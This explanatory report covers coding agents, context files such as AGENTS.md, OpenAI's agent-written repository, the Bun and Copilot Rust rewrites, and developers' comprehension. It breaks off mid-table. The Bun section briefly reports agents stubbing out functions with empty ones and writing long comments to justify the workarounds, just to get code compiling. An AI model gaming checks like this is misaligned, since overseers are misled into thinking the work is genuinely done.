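# Codebases restructured for AI agents, and whether developers still understand their own code

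## Coding agents, codebases and what it means to know one

A codebase, or repository, is the full set of a software project's files and the history of their changes. For most of the history of programming, people wrote those files and other people read them. Since 2025, coding agents have done a growing share of the writing. These are language models that read files, edit them and run commands in a loop until they judge a programming task done. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the code editor Cursor.

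Since coding agents arrived, teams have begun to reorganize their projects so that agents can find their way around. The people responsible for the code now write less of it, and often read less of it too. Both changes concern what a developer or an agent needs to know to change a codebase safely.

### One discount, made by hand

In this invented example, the owner of an online shop wants to give regular customers 5% off from their tenth order on. The steps involved are typical.

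The developer who has maintained the shop's software for three years opens the invoice file without having to search for it and adds four lines that give regular customers 5% off, after any coupon and before tax. The developer then opens the file with the refund code, which recalculates each refund from the catalogue price and the coupon instead of looking up what the customer paid. Without a change there too, the shop would refund €80 for an item that a regular customer bought for €76. Nothing in the invoice file shows this, but the developer remembers it because the shop once refunded too much after a sale, and it took an evening to find out why. Another line rounds the price of each item separately instead of rounding the total. It looks like a mistake, but the developer leaves it alone because the shop's accountant asked for it on the phone two years ago.

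The developer then runs the tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a €10 coupon on a €50 order should give €40. Once all the tests pass, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the shared code. A colleague reads the diff, which lists the lines added and removed, and asks what refunds have to do with a discount. The developer explains, so two people now know about the refunds, and the colleague approves the change.

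### The same discount, made by an agent

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. The model on its own takes in text and produces text. The harness, meaning the software and instructions around the model, connects it to the files and the command line. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop in Codex, and other agents work in much the same way.

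The harness first puts together a prompt. It contains descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, the name of the current folder, and any standing instructions, such as those in a context file the team keeps in the repository. The request for the discount comes last. Software turns this text into tokens, whole numbers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary (often a word or a piece of one), and the model produces new tokens in reply. The reply is either a final message to the user or a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a command.

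For the discount, the model's first reply might be a search for the word "discount". The harness runs the search, appends the matches to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. The next reply is a call to read the invoice file, and the harness appends the file. An edit follows, then a command to run the tests. If a test fails, the harness appends the error message too, and the model tries to fix the problem in its next reply. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, such as one saying that the discount has been added and the tests pass. Depending on its settings, the agent may also save the change to the project's history as a commit and open a pull request.

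The loop stops when the model's output signals that the work is complete, even if the work is wrong. Tests are the main outside check, and they cover only what someone thought to include. If every refund test in the shop uses a customer with no earlier orders, those tests pass whether or not anyone has changed the refund code.

The prompt gets longer with every step, but it has to fit within the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can handle in one call. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls on a single request and so use up the window. Codex deals with this by compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a shorter list of items once it passes a certain length. The agent then continues from that list.

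Longer prompts also take more computation. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the last prompt is 100,000 tokens long, but the harness has by then sent about 5 million, because each prompt repeats the earlier tokens. The total grows with the square of the number of steps. If the beginning of the prompt is exactly the same each time, the provider can cache its computation for that part and reuse it, so the model's work grows roughly linearly. Even so, an agent that has to open thirty files to find the right one is slower and more expensive than one that opens three, which is a good part of the case for restructuring codebases.

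### What the agent starts without

When the developer comes back on Monday, they still remember three years of the shop, while a new agent session starts from a new prompt. The model has broad general knowledge of billing software from its training, quite possibly broader than the developer's, but its only information about this shop comes from the repository, whatever its tools can reach and what the user types. Last week's session and the conversations among colleagues are lost to it unless someone or something saved them in a file, and nobody recorded the accountant's phone call.

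How much this matters depends on what is missing. A strong agent may well look for every place that computes a price, find the refund code and fix it unprompted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that a model from earlier that year could do software tasks that take a person twelve hours, and fixing the shop's refunds is a much smaller task. The rounding line is harder. The code shows that the shop rounds each item, but nobody wrote down why, so an agent can't find the reason by reading more code. Given the evidence it had, an agent that removed the line to tidy the code would be acting sensibly.

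A study by Kumar and colleagues, summarised by Robbes and colleagues, gives some support for this. It observed 19 developers using Cursor and found that the main barrier to success was the agent's lack of project-specific knowledge, much of it tacit. Developers who supplied that knowledge did better, as did those who split a task into pieces instead of handing it over whole. The observations date from early 2025, when agents were much weaker, so the advice about splitting tasks may be out of date. The point about tacit knowledge is probably less dated, since a more capable agent still needs that knowledge in a form it can read.

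### What it means to know a codebase

The developer has a mental model of the shop's parts, how they affect one another, and how they came to be that way. Knowing where to find the refund code is knowledge of parts. Knowing that a new discount will cause incorrect refunds is knowledge of causes, and knowing about the phone call is knowledge of history.

Researchers usually call knowing a codebase "program comprehension". It means how well a person can explain what code does and why, judged by the task they need to do with it. The task matters because nobody holds all of a large system in their head. A developer who uses a ready-made library to send email needs to know what to pass to it and what comes back, and can ignore the rest. A developer changing an online shop's discount needs to understand its refunds but not its search page.

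*Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs*, a keynote talk by LaToza, revisits a list of developers' hard-to-answer questions about code that LaToza and Brad Myers published in 2010. The largest category is rationale, with 42 entries, which covers why someone built the code this way, why they didn't do it some other way, and whether an oddity is deliberate or a hack. Intent and implementation is next, with 32. History has 23, and the implications of a change have 21. Questions about the shop's rounding line would fit on this list.

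Finding the answers can be slow. In another study by the same pair, one developer spent 83 minutes working out how some code altered a data structure. Developers also guess, and some guesses lead to defects. One developer assumed a call was redundant because they had missed several other situations in which the program needed it.

Another example from LaToza's talk shows that developers can spend a long time reading code without understanding it. Developers with different levels of experience studied the same routine, which tracked folded lines in a text editor. An experienced developer took a minute to see that it was "just updating a cache". After 38 minutes, a less experienced developer had noticed that it computed a line number and sent a notification, but had not seen that it changed anything. Another could recite the steps in order after 51 minutes, but still could not say what they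 accomplished together.

Researchers can't inspect a mental model directly, so they set tasks that ought to be hard without one. Four are common:

- Recall. People study some code and then describe it, or write it out again, from memory.
- Predicting behaviour. People say what the program will do with a given input, such as what the shop charges for a tenth order with a coupon.
- Finding planted bugs. The researchers hide an error in the code and record whether people find it, and how fast.
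- Extending the code. People add a feature, as the developer did with the discount.

The same person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Someone could recite the rounding line without knowing what it is for, so recall alone is weak evidence of understanding. Prediction comes closer to testing whether someone understands causes. Looking for a planted bug resembles reviewing an agent's pull request. Extension is closest to ordinary work, but it tests coding skill as well as comprehension, and it measures neither if the participant can hand the task to an agent. None of the four directly tests knowledge of the reasons behind the code, which is a gap because reasons top the list of what developers find hard to learn.

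SWE-bench, for years the standard test for coding agents, gives a model a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and counts the task as solved if the resulting change passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, models' scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. A pass shows that the change works as far as the tests can tell, but not whether anyone understands it. LaToza objects that existing benchmarks of this kind look at full automation, and wants others that measure how much an assistant improves a developer's comprehension.

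### How much of the code agents write

Nobody has measured this for the whole industry. The available evidence consists of counts of the traces that agents leave, counts of pull requests, and companies' statements about themselves.

Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, for files that configure agents, commits that name an agent as author or co-author, and telltale branch names and labels on pull requests. On 21 February 2026 they estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had used an agent. The sample included only projects with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some recent activity, which left out the many abandoned and trivial repositories. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, had estimated the share at 15% to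 19% in mid-October 2025.

Agent use is much higher in newer projects. In a follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) ran the same search in early April on 12,794 projects that began after the end of August 2025, and put adoption at 72% to 76%. Among the adopters, 41% had agents involved in more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 21% of adopters in the older sample. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, so they may not show how a bank or a hospital will write software. All these percentages are also shares of projects, and a single file can be enough for a project to count as an adopter. But developers can switch the traces off, and some do, so the true figures could be higher.

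More recent figures come from GitHub's yearly report, as cited in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests, up from 17% in March. That is some 110 million agent-drafted pull requests in one month, about six times the number in March.

The leading AI companies are further along. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also makes Claude, so its engineers are hardly typical. But Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in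 April, with engineers approving the results, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

The shop's review routine gets harder to keep up at that volume. One colleague can read a four-line diff and ask about refunds, but with eight times the code per engineer, somebody has to decide what to skip. Anthropic quotes an employee who describes days when everything breaks and they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore".

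Three questions are open, and people who build software for a living disagree about all of them:

- Does rearranging a codebase for agents, with instruction files, tidier structure and more automatic checks, make the agents' work better or cheaper?
- Do the people responsible for the code lose their understanding of it when agents do most of the writing? Some researchers think so, and call the shortfall cognitive debt.
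- If reading every line is no longer practical, can a specification, a diagram or an interactive view of the program give people enough understanding to stay in control, and to notice that the refunds are wrong?

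## Reports from teams whose code is written by agents

A small team at OpenAI has tried to build software without undocumented reasons like the one behind the shop's odd rounding line, which only one developer remembered from a phone call. Agents write all of the team's code and have no access to such memories. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), by one of the team's engineers, describes how the team arranged its repository and what the engineers stopped doing themselves.

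### A million lines from an empty repository

The team started in late August 2025 with an empty repository. Codex generated the first folders, the formatting rules and the application framework from a few existing templates. It also wrote the first version of AGENTS.md, the file that gives it instructions. Nobody wrote any code by hand. The engineers typed prompts, and Codex produced the product code, the tests, the documentation, the internal tools and the scripts that manage the repository.

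Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, including documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and seven were directing it by the time Lopopolo's report came out in February 2026. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, some daily, and a few outsiders were testing it.

The average was 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, at more than 600 lines each. An engineer would have had to read over 2,000 new lines a day to cover their own share.

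Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Nobody built the same product by hand to check, and no second team used Codex in an ordinary repository. So even if the estimate is right, it's impossible to say how much of the speed came from the restructuring and how much from the model.

Progress was slow at first. Lopopolo attributes this to Codex lacking the tools and structure it needed for large goals, not to the model itself. When Codex failed at something, the engineers worked out what was missing and had Codex add it to the repository, rather than writing the code themselves.

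### A short map and a folder of documents

The team first tried putting all its guidance into one big AGENTS.md. The file took up room in the context window that the task and the code needed. The team had also stressed so many rules that the agent couldn't tell which ones mattered. Old rules stayed in the file after the code had changed, and the prose was hard to check automatically for mistakes or omissions.

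The replacement has about 100 lines and works like a table of contents. It points into a folder called docs, which contains:

- design documents, with an index that shows whether each has been verified
- product specifications
- a description of the database
- reference notes on outside tools
- plans for current and finished work

A map of the architecture and a file that grades each part of the product for quality are stored alongside these. The agent reads the short file at the start and opens the others when it needs them. In the shop, one line of AGENTS.md might point to a document on pricing that explains why the shop rounds each item separately. An agent fixing the search page would not need to load that document.

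Small changes get a throwaway plan. For complex work, the repository contains a fuller plan with a log of progress and decisions, as well as a list of known technical debt (shortcuts in the code that make later changes slower or riskier). An agent in a new session can look up decisions from earlier ones. The logs could help people too, because the reasons for a decision are the hardest thing for developers to recover from code. Lopopolo doesn't report whether the engineers read them.

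Documents go out of date, so the team automated their upkeep as well. Automatic checks look for missing links, faulty structure and stale pages. A separate agent regularly compares the documents with what the code does and opens pull requests to correct them.

Lopopolo gives the reason for all this in a caption: "What Codex can't see doesn't exist." If the team settles a design question in a chat and nobody saves the answer in the repository, the agent has no more information about it than someone hired three months later. Lopopolo calls the goal legibility. Agent legibility is how easily an agent can find and use the project information it needs from the repository and its tools.

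Legibility to the agent also affected which outside code the OpenAI team used. The team preferred technologies that people call "boring", because they change little and appear often in models' training data. Sometimes it had Codex rewrite part of a public library so that the agent could inspect and change it. One example is a small helper that limits how many tasks run at once. The team gave up some of the convenience of ready-made libraries and became responsible for more code.

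Lopopolo's evidence is that the long version of AGENTS.md failed in practice and the team was happier with the short one. Researchers have since tested in controlled experiments whether such files improve an agent's work.

### Rules that come with repair instructions

Codex copies patterns in the repository, including bad ones, and documents alone didn't stop this. The team therefore gave the product a rigid structure and had programs enforce it. Each area of the product, such as its settings, has the same layers, ordered roughly from data definitions to the screens users see: types, config, repo, service, runtime and user interface. Dependencies between layers may go in only one direction. Login and other shared services come in through a single interface.

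A rule like this limits how far a change can spread. If data definitions can't depend on a screen, redesigning the screen can't break them.

The rules are enforced by linters, which are programs that inspect code without running it and report violations. Codex wrote the team's linters, which also check names, log message formats and file sizes. Because the linters are custom-made, their error messages can include instructions for fixing the problem. The model gets these instructions right after it breaks a rule, and they take up no space in the context window until then.

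The shop could do the same. A linter might reject any refund code that reads the catalogue price, with a message to look up what the customer paid. The lesson from that evening would then apply to every agent and new colleague, even those who hadn't heard the story.

Lopopolo writes that companies usually postpone an architecture this strict until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early. Agents have considerable freedom within its boundaries. For instance, Codex must check the structure of data where it enters the system, but can choose how. When a reviewer's comment or a user's bug report reveals a general problem, the team addresses it in the documentation. If that doesn't work, the team adds an automatic rule.

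### An app that the agent can operate

As Codex produced more, people couldn't test the product as fast as it changed, so the team let Codex test it too. Each change gets its own running copy of the app, which Codex can operate in a browser, taking screenshots and inspecting the page. The copy has its own logs and performance measurements, which disappear when the task is done. Codex can therefore check whether it has met a request such as getting a service to start in under 800 milliseconds. Single runs often last more than six hours, many of them while the engineers are asleep.

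By February, Codex could work from a single prompt to reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, write a fix, operate the app to confirm that the fix worked and record a second video. It would then open a pull request, respond to feedback and merge the change, asking a person only when the task required judgement. Lopopolo warns that this depends heavily on how the team built this repository, and that others shouldn't expect it without a similar investment.

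### What the engineers gave up

In the shop, a colleague read a four-line diff and asked what refunds had to do with a discount. At OpenAI, people may review pull requests but don't have to, so such a conversation may not happen. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and keeps revising until those agents approve it.

Few checks can hold up a merge, and when a test fails only some of the time, the team often just reruns it. Lopopolo admits that this would be irresponsible on a project with less output. The argument for it is that agents can correct mistakes with little effort, while waiting slows the team down. That seems reasonable for a product in internal testing, but it is less convincing for the shop, which could pay out wrong refunds for weeks before anyone noticed.

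The code also doesn't always match the engineers' style preferences, which Lopopolo accepts as long as it is correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs". Lopopolo doesn't list legibility to people as a condition. The code may well be readable anyway, since strict layers and consistent names help human readers too, but Lopopolo offers no evidence either way.

Cleanup was the last regular job that had people working through the code. The team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". This took too long as the codebase grew, so the engineers wrote down a set of principles, such as using shared helper code instead of writing new versions of it. Codex now searches for violations on a schedule and opens small pull requests to fix them. A person can review most of these pull requests in under a minute, and they merge automatically afterward.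 This is surely more efficient, but the Friday cleanup also kept the engineers familiar with the code.

The engineers still set priorities, turn users' feedback into criteria that a change must meet, and judge the results. It is unclear whether that is enough to keep a large system in order. Lopopolo writes that the team doesn't yet know how the architecture of a fully agent-generated system holds up over years. The team had five months of experience, and many structural problems take longer to appear.

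### An outside reading

Birgitta Böckeler, an expert on AI-assisted programming at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, responded within a week in *Harness Engineering* (2026), published on the software author Martin Fowler's website. She liked the concrete detail but noticed that all the measures aim to keep the code tidy and maintainable. She would have liked to see some verification that the product does what it should.

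Codex does operate the app and film its fixes, but Lopopolo gives no count of defects. Codex also writes the code and the tests, so if it misunderstands how refunds should work, it can write incorrect refund code and a test that the code passes. Lopopolo doesn't explain how the team guards against this.

Böckeler also points out that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. The company sells Codex, and Lopopolo works there. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but a team whose experiment had failed after three months would have had much less reason to publish.

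Böckeler also worries that an older codebase may be so irregular that adding such a harness isn't worth the effort, a concern that matters more to most teams. Böckeler compares it to running an automatic code checker on a project that has never had one, "and then drowning in alerts". The OpenAI engineers started from scratch, so every file followed their rules from the beginning, yet the work still took five months and went far beyond writing a few instruction files.

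Böckeler also expects teams to lose some flexibility. OpenAI's engineers made the agents more trustworthy by restricting what the agents could build and how. If such restrictions prove necessary in general, teams may settle on a few standard structures that are easy to supervise, and developers' preferences will count for less.

### Bun: a translation made to look familiar

In 2026, several teams had agents rewrite an existing codebase in another programming language. These projects test people's understanding differently, because the engineers knew the old program well and then received a new one.

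Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Developers download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in a year in the language Zig, before language models could help. Zig requires programmers to release memory that a program no longer needs, and Bun had leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects code with many of those mistakes before it can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers a year, and writes that the team would never have done it.

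With Claude it took 11 days in May. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so Sumner works for the company that makes Claude, and he used a model that it had not yet released. The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude saved the result as a guide for other agents, and a further file recorded how long each piece of data should stay in memory.
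2. Agents translated three files as a trial, and then all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for errors, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning. Up to 64 agents worked at once.
3. The new code didn't compile. Agents worked through about 16,000 error messages as if they were a to-do list.
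4. Agents then fixed the code until it passed Bun's existing tests on every platform. The tests make more than a million individual checks. They are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version.

Sumner watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At one point, agents asked to make the code compile replaced troublesome functions with empty ones and began to write long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner responded by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, not by repairing the code by hand. The problem was gone within hours. The OpenAI team also has a policy of correcting the process that produces the code.

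The final change added just over a million lines. So that the team could maintain them, Sumner had the Rust follow the Zig as closely as possible, even where a Rust programmer would write something else. He writes, "Anyone who understands the original Zig code understands the mechanically translated Rust code". To review the change, he checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies and enforcing the guides. He also read "a lot of the code" himself, with the two versions side by side.

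The errors that got through suggest he is mostly right. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things the rewrite broke), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One bug involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. In Bun's Zig code, anything inside an assertion always runs. The Rust assertion that replaced it is left out of the finished program, along with any code inside it. Here, that code registered a file for live reloading, so the reloading sometimes failed. Someone who knew the Zig version by heart could have read the Rust line and seen nothing wrong.

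Another regression would have been easier to spot, because anyone who read the agent's comment carefully could have caught it. The agent had used a temporary value for the space Bun sets aside for file names, and left a comment that the real value would follow. The real value was never added, and some real projects ran into the much lower limit.

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, is hardly neutral, since the language had just lost its best-known user. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough to check a million lines of "unreviewed slop". "Unreviewed" is wrong, given the agents' reviews and Sumner's own reading, but the question about the tests is a good one. Testing a translation is easier because the tests only need to detect that something has changed, but Bun's tests still missed the file-name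 limit.

Another sceptic, the developer Tom Lockwood, went through the repository on 27 July. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that the team had published no new release since 12 May, and that open pull requests from Bun's bot had grown from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The finished version, Bun 1.4, was out by late August, when the programmer Simon Willison was already building a prototype with one of its new features. Sumner credited the release with fixing 128 bugs, and Claude Code had been running on the Rust code since June without much trouble. The rewrite itself therefore worked, but somebody still has to decide which of the bot's pull requests to accept.

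### Copilot: one component at a time

GitHub's rewrite was more gradual. The Copilot runtime is the harness that manages sessions, tools and model calls for GitHub's own coding agent. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner Microsoft, led its move from TypeScript to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), he calls it a rewrite that nobody could have afforded before agents. The new version has more than 800,000 lines. The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

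Each pull request in this migration replaced one component of the working program, whereas Sumner had replaced everything at once. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team shipped 135 releases along the way. The models cost about $120,000, and the work took about three weeks of Toub's time. Toub, quoted in *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026), said the rest of the team kept adding features throughout.

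Toub's colleagues reviewed the work, and GitHub also relied on automated tests. But the average pull request must have had more than 6,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, reading all the new code once would take over 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. One part of Jovanović's analysis, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), is titled "No Human Read All 800,000 Lines of Rust".

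A rewrite is a favourable case for working this way because the old program serves as the specification. Agents can compare the new behaviour with the old instead of guessing what anyone wanted. Engineer's Codex adds that agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. For example, a translation would probably preserve the shop's rounding line, but an agent that rebuilt the invoicing code from a description of what it should do could easily leave the line out.

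Existing knowledge of the code also helped. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, Gergely lists conditions for repeating Sumner's success, including a very thorough set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well. Sumner knew Bun that well because he had written much of it himself. OpenAI's engineers wrote none of their product's code, so they would start a rewrite without the knowledge that comes from writing it.

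### Getting lost in one's own project

Some developers have written about no longer understanding code that agents wrote for them. Willison (2026) experimented on personal projects by asking an agent for entire features without reviewing how it built them. This worked "surprisingly well", but he reported "getting lost in my own projects". He no longer had a firm idea of what they could do or how they worked. Each additional feature became harder to reason about, until he could no longer decide with confidence what to do next.

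Willison had trouble deciding what to ask for, although the agent hadn't failed and he doesn't complain about the quality of the code. In the shop, an owner in the same position could have an agent add any discount within minutes, but might not know which discounts already existed or how a new one would combine with them. Willison was commenting on an essay by Margaret-Anne Storey about cognitive debt, and recognised the problem from these projects.

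This is one person's experience, and Willison had deliberately skipped the reviews. But he is an experienced programmer who was working on his own projects, so a lack of skill or unfamiliar goals can't explain it. The OpenAI team has also made review optional, on a much larger product, and it is unclear whether its detailed documents will prevent the same problem.

A developer can also know little about the code and still have a clear idea of the system. Julien Danjou moved a command-line tool from Python to Rust, though he says in the title of his post that he can't write Rust. Yet he explains precisely why the tool needed to start faster and which of its parts other programs should be able to reuse. Willison felt unable to make design decisions of this kind. But Danjou would presumably have to rely on an agent or a colleague to find a bug deep in the Rust code.

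All of these accounts depend on what people say about their own understanding. Sumner writes that the new codebase feels very similar to the old one, and Willison writes that he felt lost. Either could be mistaken, and none of the teams reports testing its engineers' comprehension, for example with planted bugs. Lopopolo, whose team had the least contact with its code, doesn't discuss how well the engineers know it.

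## Experiments on instruction files written for agents

OpenAI's engineers replaced a long AGENTS.md with a short one because agents worked badly with the long one, but Lopopolo doesn't report a trial with no file. Several research groups have tested agents with and without these files, and found a much smaller benefit than the files' popularity would suggest.

### What a context file contains

A context file is an ordinary text file, usually in the project's top folder, that the harness adds to the prompt at the start of every session. AGENTS.md began as a file for Codex and became an open format in August 2025. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, and has also read AGENTS.md since 18 September 2026.

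According to the AGENTS.md website, more than 60,000 open-source repositories use the format. For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular and recently active GitHub projects in October. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Where a project had both, CLAUDE.md usually just pointed to AGENTS.md.

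The median project had 818 words of instructions. Zarzycki used language models to split the text into statements and sort them. On average about half were rules, 30% described the project, and the rest were references such as commands and pointers to other files. Most projects had rules about code conventions, building the software and how the agent should work. Only about a quarter of the instructions came with a reason. A rule without a reason might stop an agent from removing the shop's odd rounding line, but the next developer still wouldn't know that the accountant had asked for that line.

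Agents write some of this text. Claude Code and Codex have a command, /init, that makes the agent inspect the repository and write the instruction file, and about 16% of the projects' instructions show signs of having been generated this way. Teams edit most of the files later, so many contain both a model's writing and a developer's.

The shop's file might contain the lines below. Those in bold hold something that an agent could not find in the code.

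| Line in the shop's AGENTS.md | Could an agent find this out without the file? |
|---|---|
| Invoices are in the billing folder, refunds in the refunds folder. | Yes, by listing the folders |
| Run the tests with "npm test". | Yes, from the project's settings |
| A change to prices usually needs a change to refunds. | Yes, by tracing the refund code, if it thinks to look |
| The full set of tests takes 25 minutes. Run only the ones for the code you changed. | Only by starting the full set and waiting |
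| **Keep rounding each item separately. The accountant requires it.** | No, the code shows the rounding but not the reason |
| **New code stores prices in whole cents. We haven't converted the older files yet.** | No, and the older files suggest the opposite |

Nothing forces the model to follow any of these lines. According to *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for agents, vendors' own guides describe such files as advisory and recommend hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs automatically, for rules that must always hold. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) adds that the files have no built-in check on whether the agent followed them, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed.

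### The same tasks with and without a file

SWE-bench couldn't be used to test context files written by developers, because its repositories don't have any. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, therefore created 138 new tasks for *Evaluating AGENTS.md* from 12 lesser-known Python projects that do have them.

Each task starts from the repository as it was just before a real pull request. A model turned the pull request into a detailed description of the problem that didn't reveal the solution, and wrote tests for it. The researchers reviewed the tests and loosened those for 25 tasks, for example where a test required the exact wording of an error message. As in SWE-bench, success meant passing all the tests. The researchers also used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from 11 popular projects.

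Four agents attempted every task: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder, a small model that anyone can download. Each agent attempted each task once without a context file and once with a file written by its own /init command. On the 138 new tasks, each agent also made one attempt with the developers' context file.

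Model-written files didn't improve success rates, which fell by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks. Both drops were small enough to be chance. The cost of running the model rose by 20% and 23% respectively, far too consistently for chance to explain.

Context files written by developers raised the average success rate from 59.6% to 62.0%, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the files made no difference (p = 0.21). The developers' files beat the model-written ones by about 4 points (p = 0.038). So a team that wants a context file should probably write it by hand, but these results don't show that it needs one.

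### The price of one more solved task

Gloaguen and colleagues publish success rates and average costs for each agent, so readers can calculate how the developers' files affected both on the 138 new tasks.

| Agent | Solved without a file | Solved with the developers' file | Extra cost of all 138 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 101 | 97 | $21 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 90 | 94 | $22 |
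| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 75 | 77 | $1 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 63 | 74 | $3 |
| All four | 329 | 342 | $47 |

With an instruction file, the agents solved thirteen more tasks for an extra $47, or about $3.60 each. Without a file, they spent about $254 to solve 329 tasks, or 77 cents each. The extra solutions therefore cost nearly five times as much per task, though $3.60 is still much less than the cost of an hour of a developer's time.

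The 13 extra solved tasks may not be a real gain. Based on the p-value, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 7 fewer solved tasks to about 33 more. At the top of that range, each extra solution costs $1.40. At the bottom, the team pays more and solves fewer tasks. The results also differed widely between agents. Qwen's small model accounts for 11 of the 13, while Claude Code cost $21 more and solved four fewer. Each agent tried each task only once per condition, so these differences could also be luck.

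### Why the overviews didn't help

The agents did act on the context files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python projects, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than once per hundred tasks when the file didn't mention it. Agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files when a context file was present. GPT-5.2 produced about 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files, which Gloaguen and colleagues take as a sign that the additional instructions made the tasks harder.

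This extra activity accounts for most of the cost. The files are short (the developers' versions average 641 words), and longer ones did not cost more. When the researchers deleted the sections on testing from the model-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again, the cost fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success.

Many of the context files included an overview of the codebase, as the format's website recommends. The files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps agents took before first touching a file that the real pull request had changed. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with a context file. It ran several commands to find the file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the text was already in its prompt.

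The likely reason is that the overviews repeated what agents could find anyway. To test this, the researchers deleted all other documentation from the repositories and ran three of the agents again. Without that documentation, the model-written files raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. In the shop example, the line about folders would help only if listing the folders were difficult.

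Repository guidance can help a sufficiently limited agent. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) tested a small Qwen model limited to about 16,000 tokens of context, which a few long files would fill. They had the model invent bugs for each repository, try to fix them, and revise the guidance wherever it failed. The agent solved 25.5% of tasks with no guidance, 28.3% with a first version and 33.0% with the revised one. The revised guidance helped the agent reach the right file and produce a change that the tests could evaluate. About 59% of such changes were correct, with or without guidance.

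That fits with the ETH Zurich experiment, where Qwen's small model gained the most. Four agents are too few to confirm the pattern, but if it is real, a map of the codebase becomes less useful as agents get better at searching, while the lines in bold in the shop's file stay useful.

### Less time in one study, more money in another

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) seems to contradict all this, but it measured how efficiently the agent worked, not whether its changes were correct. The researchers had Codex redo 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without. With the file, the median time fell from 99 seconds to 70, a drop of 28.6%, and median output tokens fell by 16.6%. Developers who write these files have often cited results like this in their favour. The researchers looked through only 50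 of the changes, to check that the agent had made a serious attempt.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (July 2026), Khatri tried to settle the question with newer models, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The agents worked on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects, three times per condition. The conditions were no context file, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, and a folder of topic pages to open when needed, like the one OpenAI's team uses.

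| Agent | No file | Full AGENTS.md | Topic pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
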